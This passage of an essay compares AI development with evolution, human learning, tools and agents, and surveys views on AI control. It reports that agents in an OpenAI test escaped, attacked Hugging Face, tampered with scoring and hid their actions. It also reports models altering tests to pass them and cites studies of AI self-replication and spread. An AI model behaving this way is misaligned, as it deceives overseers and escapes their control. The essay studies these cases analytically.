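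Pope says a developer could repeat the human leap for the same reasons only by building an obvious inner learner whose rewards made no reference to human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation power than the process that trains it, and letting it run without supervision. He compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines instead of hubcaps. The cars would explode, but other carmakers would learn nothing about their own fuel tanks.

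He still thinks that AI could advance very quickly by either of two routes:

- AI systems could contribute to AI research, with a sharp acceleration around the time their contributions exceed those of people.
- AI systems could seek out new training data for themselves, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists.

Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, because researchers can already experiment with early versions. He considers the second riskier, since a model's training data affects its values much more than its architecture does. If models write or choose the data for later models, small shifts in values could build up over several rounds.

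He also expects methods of training good behaviour to survive most technical advances. He lists eight such methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and eleven recent advances in ability. Across the 88 possible pairs, he expects no advance to wreck a method, though some methods would need adjusting. He suggests testing randomly chosen pairs. Mowshowitz replies that the worry was always about systems much more capable than today's, so success with current ones is only weak evidence. The experiments could still reveal a problem early, even though they could not rule out later ones.

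### Whether a known cause makes the human case irrelevant

Pope concludes that if researchers understand what caused the human leap and that cause is absent from AI development, nobody should cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. This is a strict version of Hesse's causal condition.

Mowshowitz answers that the same standard would rule out most arguments from history, since past causes rarely recur in exactly the same form. He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach its present state, and that humans consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He thinks almost everyone would find that history reassuring about AI. If it would have made a sudden break between ability and goals seem less likely, he argues, then the actual history should make such a break seem more likely.

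The less confident we are in Pope's explanation of the human leap, the more that leap suggests that minds in general tend to leap suddenly. Suppose someone starts by giving that idea a 50% chance. If Pope is right about the cause, humans would have leapt whether or not minds in general tend to, so the leap is no evidence for the idea. Suppose that if he is wrong, the human leap had a 90% chance of happening in a world where minds tend to leap and a 30% chance in one where they don't.

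| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Chance that minds tend to leap, after considering human history |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 0% | 75% |

With these illustrative numbers, Mowshowitz is right that the human case is still some evidence, but it should barely change the view of someone who finds Pope mostly convincing. The important question is therefore whether Pope has correctly explained the human leap.

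Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's conditions for repeating the leap are too demanding. In his view, an inner learner would only have to be better than the process that trains it at whatever mattered, without being billions of times more powerful or the result of a deliberate choice.

### Culture before humans

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputes Pope's biology in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Parents of many species already passed on more than genes. Young animals learn by watching adults, and they inherit useful microbes, chemical signals from the womb and features of the landscape such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. Kulveit infers that monkeys already had a powerful system for imitation.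 He asks why, if passing on knowledge was such an easy advantage to gain, evolution had left so much of it unused.

Some of these examples are weak. A dam helps young beavers but does not teach them how to build another. Mirror neurons might help an animal copy a movement, but monkeys rarely imitate new actions, and copying a movement does not teach the animal why it works. One reader replied that none of these channels could carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Another contrasted modern humans with Neanderthals, whose stone tools he said hardly improved over about 500,000 years. Neanderthals clearly taught each other to make tools, so being able to pass on some skills was not enough for rapid progress.

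Kulveit's reply about language is a bigger problem for Pope. He suggests that language may have been a discovery that suddenly made existing channels for passing on information far more useful. He illustrates this with a fantasy world in which anyone who recites a particular 128-bit message can cast a spell that greatly improves their chances of survival. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits long before anyone found the right message.

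Kulveit favours the account in which culture became a second evolutionary process. Ideas spread from brain to brain, varied and competed much faster than genes could, which led to the use of fire, trade and new ways of cooperating. He stresses that he is not an expert on human evolution and that nobody knows which of these changes mattered most. Genes have also been adapting to culture for some 10,000 generations, so an ability that distinguishes humans today may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. Kulveit compares mistaking the result for the cause to concluding from the loyalty of chihuahuas that wolves became dogs because they were unusually loyal.

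His account gives some support to the idea of sudden change, because a search running on top of AI systems might find something equally powerful. But he doubts that anyone can draw firm conclusions from human evolution in either direction. He also notes that evolution kept brains mostly in line with genetic fitness in every species except humans. Soares could answer that no other animal became capable enough for a mismatch to matter.

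### Agents that keep memories and train successors

Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4 and then asking about it in a new conversation, where the model would no longer have the information. This resembles Pope's picture of animals before culture, because developers keep what a network learns in training but have often discarded what it learns during use.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes the files in which coding agents keep instructions and notes for later sessions as a way of learning through text instead of weights. An agent that reads what an earlier one discovered about a program does not have to discover it again. Human culture works similarly, since teachers pass on knowledge through words and demonstrations rather than by copying their synapses.

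The first people to accumulate culture began with very little, so almost anything they preserved was a large addition. An AI agent has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so its notes about one company's software may save hours of work but add little to what it knows about the world. Because the notes stay outside the weights, the model also has to reread them each time, which uses up space in its input. Memory files therefore seem to bring back the mechanism that Pope describes, but without the enormous amount of wasted learning that it drew on.

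Training successors could have a larger effect, because the new model absorbs the knowledge into its weights. Constitutional AI, which already existed when Pope wrote, has a language model rewrite its own answers to follow a set of principles and then trains it on the improved versions. Pope accepts that such methods resemble culture more closely than anything else in AI, but he expects them to run into limits unless the systems also collect new data. For example, a model can't find out how an untested drug affects patients just by reorganising what it already knows about biology.

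Mowshowitz thinks this concedes most of the argument. In his view, AI systems that help with AI research are doing what people did when they learned how to teach other people. If an AI could do a human researcher's work and a company ran many fast copies of it, he sees no reason progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. That could happen even if companies automated the work one part at a time. Pope would say that this is an argument about AI research and needs no support from evolution. Humans never redesigned their own brains during their leap, so human history has no example of that kind of feedback.

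Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may also come closer to Pope's conditions than the models of 2023 did. In his review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes how models trained on problems with automatically checked answers learned to break a problem into steps and try different strategies. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model might write 20,000 tokens of working before it receives any signal, and nobody supervises the individual steps of that inner process. But the 1.2 billion changes in Pope's estimate are 60,000 times as many, and writing a token is not the same as learning something. The reward also changes the weights that produced the reasoning, whereas evolution cannot directly correct a brain's thoughts.

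Researchers could measure how much of the old mechanism has returned by giving one series of agents the notes and training data of its predecessors, making another start afresh with the same amount of computing, and seeing how quickly the gap between them grows. A steady gap would favour Pope's argument, and one that suddenly widened would favour his critics.

### Karpathy's animals and ghosts

Pope would replace evolution with human learning as the main comparison, but Karpathy thinks neither fits well. Sutton wants a machine that would learn everything from its own experience. Karpathy thinks this would be a great breakthrough, but he doubts that the usual examples show it is within reach. One of them is AlphaZero, which plays Go, a game he regards as essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses.

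Animals are the other example, but they don't start from nothing. Karpathy argues that much of what people call learning in young animals is really maturation, the unfolding of something already built in. A newborn zebra would make little progress if it moved its muscles at random until something earned a reward. Its genes give its brain a good starting point, and if Zador is right about the genome, they must do this through compact wiring rules. An artificial network with billions of weights also needs a starting point. Developers cannot run evolution again, so they train the network on data from the internet, which is why Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

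Language models begin by learning to copy human text, which is an unusual way to learn. Pretraining pushes the model toward the correct next word at every step, while animals watch each other but aren't forced to produce the correct action each time. The closest case Karpathy can think of is a parent guiding a child's hand to bring a spoon to the child's mouth, and he isn't sure the child's brain learns from that movement. People also choose the examples for later training and design the tasks for reinforcement learning, so they influence every stage.

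Karpathy therefore groups pretraining with evolution, while Pope groups it with learning in a lifetime.

| Process | What changes | What signal changes it | Who can inspect the result | What is inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | How common different genes are in a population | Survival and reproduction, including that of relatives | Nobody while it shaped early humans; biologists can now read genomes | Genes |
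| Within-lifetime learning | Synapses in one brain | Rewards, pain and errors in prediction | Other people, mainly through behaviour; scientists can record a small part of the activity | Nothing directly; culture passes on a fraction |
| Pretraining | All the weights of one network | Error in predicting human text | Developers, who can copy the network, test it and read every weight, though they understand few of them | Exact copies keep everything; a new model usually gets only data, code and methods |
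| Reinforcement learning | The same weights | Rewards for tasks that developers choose | Developers, who can also read the attempts that earned rewards | Exact copies keep everything; developers may train a new model on successful attempts |

The most important difference for safety is in the column on inspection, and Soares concedes this advantage over natural selection to developers. It doesn't show whether they will notice a bad goal in time, and neither does the comparison with human learning, because parents and teachers sometimes miss bad goals too.

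Karpathy's picture does explain some odd failures. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, from which Willison (2025) published an extract, Karpathy described writing nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot. Coding models kept misinterpreting the code because it departed from the usual methods they had learned from the internet. One would expect this from a system that began by imitating common examples.

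In *The space of minds*, written about two months after *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy puts more weight on what each process rewards. He notes that brains and language models also differ in their materials, how they learn and how they run, but he thinks the difference in objectives matters most because it determines what each kind of mind eventually becomes. Animals live among rivals and allies, so much of the brain evolved to work out what others think and whom to trust. Language models faced no such pressure, although the text they imitate is full of people making these judgments.

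Karpathy (2026) returns to the idea in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an account of his talk that a language model wrote and he posted after reading it through. The summary describes language models as lacking biological drives and curiosity in the animal sense, and attributes their uneven abilities largely to what companies choose to train. For instance, GPT-4's improvement at chess may have come from extra chess games in its training data rather than a general rise in intelligence. On this view, anyone predicting what a model will do well should ask which tasks its developers could check automatically and which were worth paying for.

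In the original essay, Karpathy thought that further training might gradually make ghosts more like animals, since the two have different starting points but may not be fundamentally incompatible. He thought it just as possible that they would move further apart permanently, as aeroplanes did from birds. He attached a "double digit percent uncertainty" to his own views.

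## The case that AI is a tool

Pope and Karpathy disagree about which kind of mind an AI system resembles. Other researchers see an AI system as something that people make and operate, like a search engine or a power grid, and think it is a mistake to compare it to a mind at all. They think anyone who wants to predict its effects should study the people and organisations around it.

### Google Maps and the separate steps

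In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that its researchers took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent, and he gave Google Maps as a counterexample.

Route-planning software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If it counts each pound of toll as three extra minutes, a motorway that takes 40 minutes and costs £5 scores 55. A free main road that takes 50 minutes scores 50, so it ranks first. A driver who doesn't mind the toll can set the penalty to zero, which puts the motorway first. The program doesn't score whether the driver follows its recommendation, so nothing in its code favours tricking the driver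 into taking the main road.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that begin in the same way.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, P, using the existing data | The same calculation |
| 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of the best action and the alternatives to it | Carry out the action |

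A self-driving car could calculate its route exactly as Google Maps does and then drive it. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether the program acts on the result or reports it. IBM's Watson, which gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its best candidates with a score for each. A tool is programmed to work out and report what would maximise P, not to maximise it, so Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. Nearly all software could already run this way, and he thought people should expect the same of AGI.

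He also answered several objections. If an AI improved its own code, programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. If an AI needed more data, it could recommend ways to collect them, or use a short list of safe methods chosen in advance. And if people built agents to get ahead of their rivals, the remedy would be security measures against reckless programmers. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that competition would favour agents anyway, which is an objection to relying on tools rather than to the definition.

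Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, replied in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that the danger would then lie in how the program summarised its plans. The best plan for ending disease would probably be a long series of emails, funding decisions and computer commands that nobody could judge unaided. Users would depend on the program's summary, so programmers would have to define what made a summary good. If they defined a good summary as one that people later approve of, a plan that altered people's minds could score very well. Armstrong added that plans would tend to involve using the AI again because it is so useful, even though the AI itself has no preferences.

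Readers of Armstrong's essay identified what is probably the central question, which is whether the program scores the plan or its own report, for example when it compares two designs for a bridge.

| Design | Value if built | Chance that people build it after reading the report | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Eye-catching | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

Suppose a program must recommend one of two bridge designs, a plain one that would be better if built and an eye-catching one that people are more likely to build. A program that scores each design as if it had already been built recommends the plain one, and persuading people doesn't raise its score. If the program instead scores its report by what happens afterwards, it recommends the eye-catching design, and a misleading description raises its score further. Google Maps and Karnofsky's tool both score plans the first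 way. Chatbots are harder to classify because developers train them partly on whether people like their answers.

Karnofsky's separation of calculation from action still exists in today's coding agents. The language model writes a command and ordinary software runs it, so a developer can make the software ask the user's permission each time. But he also expected people to be able to inspect the calculation as a list of actions and scores, and a language model has no such list. Its explanation of a recommendation is more generated text, which may not match the process that produced the recommendation. Calculation and action are also less separate than they were, because some models now act during the calculation as well as after it. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) identifies the main innovation in OpenAI's o3 as reinforcement learning that taught the model to search the web and use other software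 while working out an answer.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, use the word "tool" more broadly. Their main statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They offer its title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They use "normal" to mean that AI is not "a separate species", a phrase close to the image Suleyman recommends. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

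Their claim is about AI's relationship to society. They leave open whether an individual user is better off thinking of a chatbot as a tool or as an intern. A program that runs its own commands is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it can still be a normal technology if companies decide where to use it and can withdraw it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns methods into products; and adoption, when people and firms start using the products. Narayanan gives an example in a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models (the invention) led to AI code editors (the innovation), which individuals have begun to use to make simple apps (early adoption). He puts extreme personalisation of software at a later stage, when people adapt their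 habits to the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the later stages by the same amount.

Electricity is the standard precedent for slow adoption. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on separate machines. Caution also slows adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. In 2021 researchers found that a program many American hospitals used to predict sepsis had missed two-thirds of the cases at one medical centre, which the developer's own tests had not revealed.

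The prediction about control depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world. A model that could run a company has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the bank account and the authority to sign contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who warn about AGI confuse the two, and that once they are separated, there is no point at which control becomes impossible. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their forecast that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it.

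The distinction is sound, but it assumes that power comes only from people's decisions. A capable program might gain access that nobody meant to give it. In a rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of the essay's theses, including that adoption will be slow and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor said after the incidents of 2026

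In a later article, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed" (quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*). But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that nobody had deployed broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They admit that they gave too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, because they had put too little emphasis on how uneven its abilities are.

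They think the main framework still holds. Alignment changes an AI system to make it less likely to do harm, while control restricts it from outside. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI did not use them. They therefore think extra money would probably achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how the companies run themselves. They also say the incidents support their prediction of gradual change, since the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

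That last argument is incomplete because it can include only the incidents that somebody found. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who worries that future groups of agents could hide their actions better and that another warning this clear may not come in time.

The position has also changed. The 2025 essay held that people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. The 2026 essay says that control "is not a solved problem" and that the methods must keep improving as agents do. This may require only steady engineering, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope. But it weakens the comparison with electricity, since electric current never became better at getting through insulation.

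### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

A more specific proposal came from the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they say the debate about whether large models are intelligent agents is misconceived. They compare the models with cultural technologies such as writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies, which let very large numbers of people coordinate.

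Social technologies work by throwing information away. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose ideas about the mind had influenced Rosenblatt, used the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know the mine exists. The price is a "lossy" summary, meaning nobody can recover the details from it. Government statistics are lossy too. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

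Farrell and colleagues regard a language model as a lossy summary of human writing that people can rearrange, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. An intelligent agent, by contrast, observes a changing world, revises its beliefs and invents new goals. They think people mistake models for agents because of an old habit of telling stories about invented characters, and note that people also talk about markets and states as if they were agents.

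Their predictions differ from those of people who expect superintelligence:

- Models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform.
- The owners of models will come into conflict with the people whose writing the models depend on, as publishers have with authors.
- Models could help science by connecting ideas from distant fields, if people design them for variety.
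- New institutions will have to limit the harm, as libel law did for print and deposit insurance for banks, and people will have to fight for them.

The mechanism test supports the first prediction, because any statistical method that aims for a low average error will sacrifice rare cases to common ones, whether it summarises economic data or text. The claim that models are not agents is less secure, because it rests mostly on how pretraining works. The *Science* article says that models "simply sample and generate text". This is a fair description of a system that has only learned to predict words, but it leaves out much of what happens when a coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and tries something else. The article says that future systems might be more like agents, but that larger versions of current designs will not be agents on the strength of their size alone.

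Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. They write that optimisers adjust a language model's weights during training, but that the model itself is not an optimiser. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, they accept that there is a base optimiser but deny that there is an inner one. They cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned.

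Most of their paper is about power. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the result at the higher grade, at the expense of the farmers. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar contests over AI, and they doubt that it would carry out a leader's orders without distortion. If a government used a language model to report on its junior officials, for example, the officials would write their documents to mislead the model.

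However, a thing can be both a social technology and an agent. A company is an arrangement of people and rules, yet it can pursue market share and change its methods when a rival cuts prices. That meets the ordinary definition of an agent, which doesn't require a mind. Comparing AI to a bureaucracy therefore doesn't rule out that AI pursues goals.

### Borrowed goals

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees. The goal of keeping the room warm belongs to whoever set the dial, even though it is natural to say that the thermostat is trying to achieve it. A philosopher applies the same reasoning to AI agents in an essay that the Australian Computer Society (ACS) republished from The Conversation in November 2026.

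The essay starts from Franz Brentano's view, from the 1870s, that every mental state is about something. Having a thought means picking out some part of the world, which is a task, and a task needs a goal. A book's words refer to things, but referring to them is the author's goal. So a system has mental states only if it has goals of its own. The essay grants that AI agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says these mean nothing apart from the larger goals people set. A footballer's sub-goal of getting past a defender makes sense only because the player wants to score.

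Like Bishop and Nasuto, the author ties the mind to how a living body maintains itself. Thinking began with signals about food and warmth, which developed into pleasure, pain and eventually symbols. An AI system's calculations have no such connection to the upkeep of its hardware. The author allows that artificial life might one day have goals of its own, but thinks that for now an ant is more likely to be conscious than an AI agent.

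The Hugging Face attack is a hard case for this argument. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation, and some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide some of their actions. This behaviour is still consistent with the essay, because the agents resemble a footballer who bribes the referee, and the bribe makes sense only because there is a match to win.

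But it is hard to say whose goal the tampering served. OpenAI's staff wanted to find out what the agents could do. Tampering does serve the goal of getting a high score, but a false score would have defeated the staff's purpose. Either the agents' sub-goal had no connection to what people wanted, or the agents were pursuing a goal that no person had.

The philosopher could answer that people supplied the goal by accident when they wrote the tasks and the scoring. That reasonably explains where the goal came from, but it doesn't help predict what the agents will try next. A thermostat in a room with an open window runs the heating all day. It can't close the window or heat its own sensor directly. Thermostats are harmless because they can do only one thing, regardless of where their goal came from. An AI agent that gets its goals from people poses a different kind of risk because it can take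 thousands of different actions.

The argument is stronger on consciousness and moral status, where it matters whether a system cares about anything. For forecasting, it matters more whether a system keeps choosing actions that bring some result closer, and it can do that with borrowed goals. The essay concedes this when it says that AI agents can still wreak havoc.

### Who is responsible

The essay concludes that whatever an AI agent does, a person or group is acting through it and is responsible for the outcome. Several writers made the same point about the news coverage in 2026. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that it is better to ask who approved a system, who checks its outputs and who answers for its failures. It points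 out that an unreliable system can do great harm without any ambitions if somebody gives it access and too little supervision.

Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, attributed the Hugging Face attack to the model's extra training in persistence, its lack of safeguards against hacking, and its task, which was to break into something (Every, *Agents Find a Way*, 2026). *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) adds that frightening stories about powerful agents repeat the AI companies' own account of their products. A company that says its agent escaped implies that the agent is clever, which sounds better than admitting that its staff failed to restrict it.

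These writers are right that a word like "rogue" can distract from a company's negligence. But calling something an agent need not excuse its maker. Employees are agents, and their employers often have to pay for harm they cause at work. Calling AI a tool can also shift responsibility from the maker to the user, since a company that sells a sound hammer is not usually responsible for what a burglar does with it. Naming a responsible person does not guarantee that the person has control, either. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that someone may be legally responsible for a system but have very little control over it because they cannot understand it or stop it in time.

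The opposite worry is that people who deny that AI is an agent will overlook a danger. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. It copied itself onto about 6,000 machines within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris had programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but also to ignore the answer one time in seven, in case administrators faked it. Copies piled up until many computers stopped working. The worm had no mind or desires, and a court convicted Morris, but neither fact made the worm easier to stop while it was spreading.

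The worm had only a few ways to break in, and it faded within days once administrators closed them. An AI agent that finds one route blocked may look for another. Engineers who think of it as an ordinary tool will plan for faults and misuse, but may never test what it does when they block it.

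## The case that AI is a new kind of agent

Researchers have built a formal test of agency on the idea that a program acts as an agent when it looks for another route after somebody blocks the first. People who call AI a new kind of agent often mean more than this. Some mean that AI is a new species. Others expect natural selection among competing AI systems to favour those that prioritise their own spread. Still others think the new agent is a whole society of AI systems and people. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

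### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging agency by how well an observer can predict behaviour. Someone who uses physics to work out where a falling rock will land takes what Dennett called the physical stance. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven, assuming that it works as its maker intended, takes the design stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever its beliefs suggest will achieve those goals. Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

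Chess programs were among Dennett's main examples. Nobody could predict a strong program's next move by tracing its circuits, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves. The stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts the same behaviour as "its switch closes below 20 degrees". He accepted this and treated the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree.

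The stance is useful with a coding agent across many kinds of task. An observer who assumes that the agent is trying to make a program pass its tests will expect it to read error messages, change the code and try again. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected answers, or altered the tests. Assuming that the model wants to pass the tests predicts this unrequested behaviour better than assuming that it does what the user asks. Whether training gave the model a lasting goal of that kind is a separate question that depends on experiments.

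Under Dennett's approach, whether something counts as an agent depends largely on the observer. A rock that happens to fit a drainpipe stops the water completely, so an observer could say that it wants to block the flow.

### An experiment for finding agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the observer's judgement with an experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing actions if those actions had different effects. A company that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock does not, since it would not change shape to fit a wider pipe.

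Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes it slip three times out of four, because choosing left then usually takes it right. A clockwork toy that always ran right would have done as well as the mouse in the original set-up, but it would never switch. Watching what a system does is therefore not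 enough, and the experimenter has to change something.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch the machine on in a cold room, so it fails. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the system usually follows a fixed policy and would have to train again to adapt, so the training process is the agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them, which is close to the argument that AI has only borrowed goals.

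Suppose the command a coding agent uses to run a program's tests has changed and now only checks the layout of the code. A capable agent would notice the unexpected output, find the right command and use that instead, without any change to its weights. A chess program is harder to classify. If a programmer changes how knights move and enters the new rule into the part of the program that looks ahead, the program will choose different moves. But it can't discover the rule by playing, and entering the rule might count as either informing the program or redesigning it.

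| System | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly | No, though its designers would |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Only if someone enters the new rules |
| Coding agent | Yes, across many tasks | Often, if it can see the results |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test because its result depends on how a researcher draws the diagram of causes. Two diagrams of essentially the same situation can give different results if only one shows the rules behind each event as separate items. The coding agent's policy, for example, never changed if "policy" means its fixed way of responding to every possible output, but it did change if "policy" means what the agent did in this task. The same doubt applies to the mouse, whose brain also has fixed ways of learning. To find out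 whether blocking a system will stop it, it is more useful to count what the system does in the task.

The main objection to this line of argument is that passing such tests is easy and proves little. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that the intentional stance works for chess programs but call a program's goal of winning "conditional, myopic, circumscribed, and non-reflective". A chess program has no information about what it is or how people trained it, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. The newsletter Notes from the Circus points out that Anthropic's guide for engineers describes agents as little more than language models using tools in a loop, and adds that choosing actions that lead to an outcome does not show concern for that outcome. Both points are fair, but coding agents already fall between a chess program and a person, since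 their training text contains a lot about AI systems and how companies test them.

### A digital species

In his 2024 talk, Mustafa Suleyman justified the phrase "digital species" partly by listing traits that AI systems share with living companions, including memory, personality and some ability to plan. In an August 2025 essay, "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", he warned that a system with much the same traits could soon convince people that it was conscious. He expected some of them to campaign for its rights, and he urged companies not to build AI that seems to be a person. The two positions are compatible, because a species need not consist of persons. But a listener who accepts that AI is a species of companion is close to concluding that it is a person, which Suleyman wants to prevent.

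Biologists usually define an animal species as a group whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. AI models do not breed, so any claim that they are a species has to rest on looser features, such as reproduction, inheritance and ancestry.

**Reproduction.** Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes, but people normally decide when to do so. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. However, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and another in which they spread to other computers by exploiting weaknesses in them. These studies show that some systems can copy themselves, but not that a population of them lives by reproducing. The copies are also normally exact, whereas a human child has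 about 70 mutations that neither parent had.

AI inherits more than animals do. A new model may receive its predecessor's weights, and it nearly always receives data, code and methods. It can also inherit what its predecessor learned in use, whereas a blacksmith's children are not born with the strong arms their parent developed through work. In a press release about a paper on "evolvable AI" by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

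Lines of descent in AI often merge, whereas those of animals mostly branch. Developers borrow methods from their competitors, publish weights for others to modify, and train one company's model on the outputs of another's. Boudry and Friederich compare this with bacteria, which pass genes to unrelated neighbours. It is hard to say where one bacterial species ends and another begins, and the same is true of AI models.

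AI has inheritance and a tangled ancestry, but it doesn't reproduce without anyone's permission, which is the feature of a species that made Suleyman's image alarming. It also lacks the evolutionary history that gave animals their drives. *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 article, argues that much speculation about AI overlooks this difference. Calling AI a species therefore gives little reason to expect animal-like drives, unless AI systems are starting to undergo natural selection themselves.

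### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they are. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. He starts from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection, none of which mentions DNA:

1. **Variation:** individuals differ. AI agents differ in their goals, their abilities and the limits that their developers place on them.
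2. **Retention, or inheritance:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks says that this does not require reproduction, because even a model trained from scratch reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked before.
3. **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others. Companies copy and imitate the agents that serve them best.

Web browsers met these conditions. Chrome spread because users liked its features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks thinks the process becomes dangerous when it acts on agents, because it will favour selfish ones. By "selfish" he means only that an agent's behaviour spreads its own kind at others' expense. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even though he doesn't understand genetics, because the killing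 frees the mother to bear his own.

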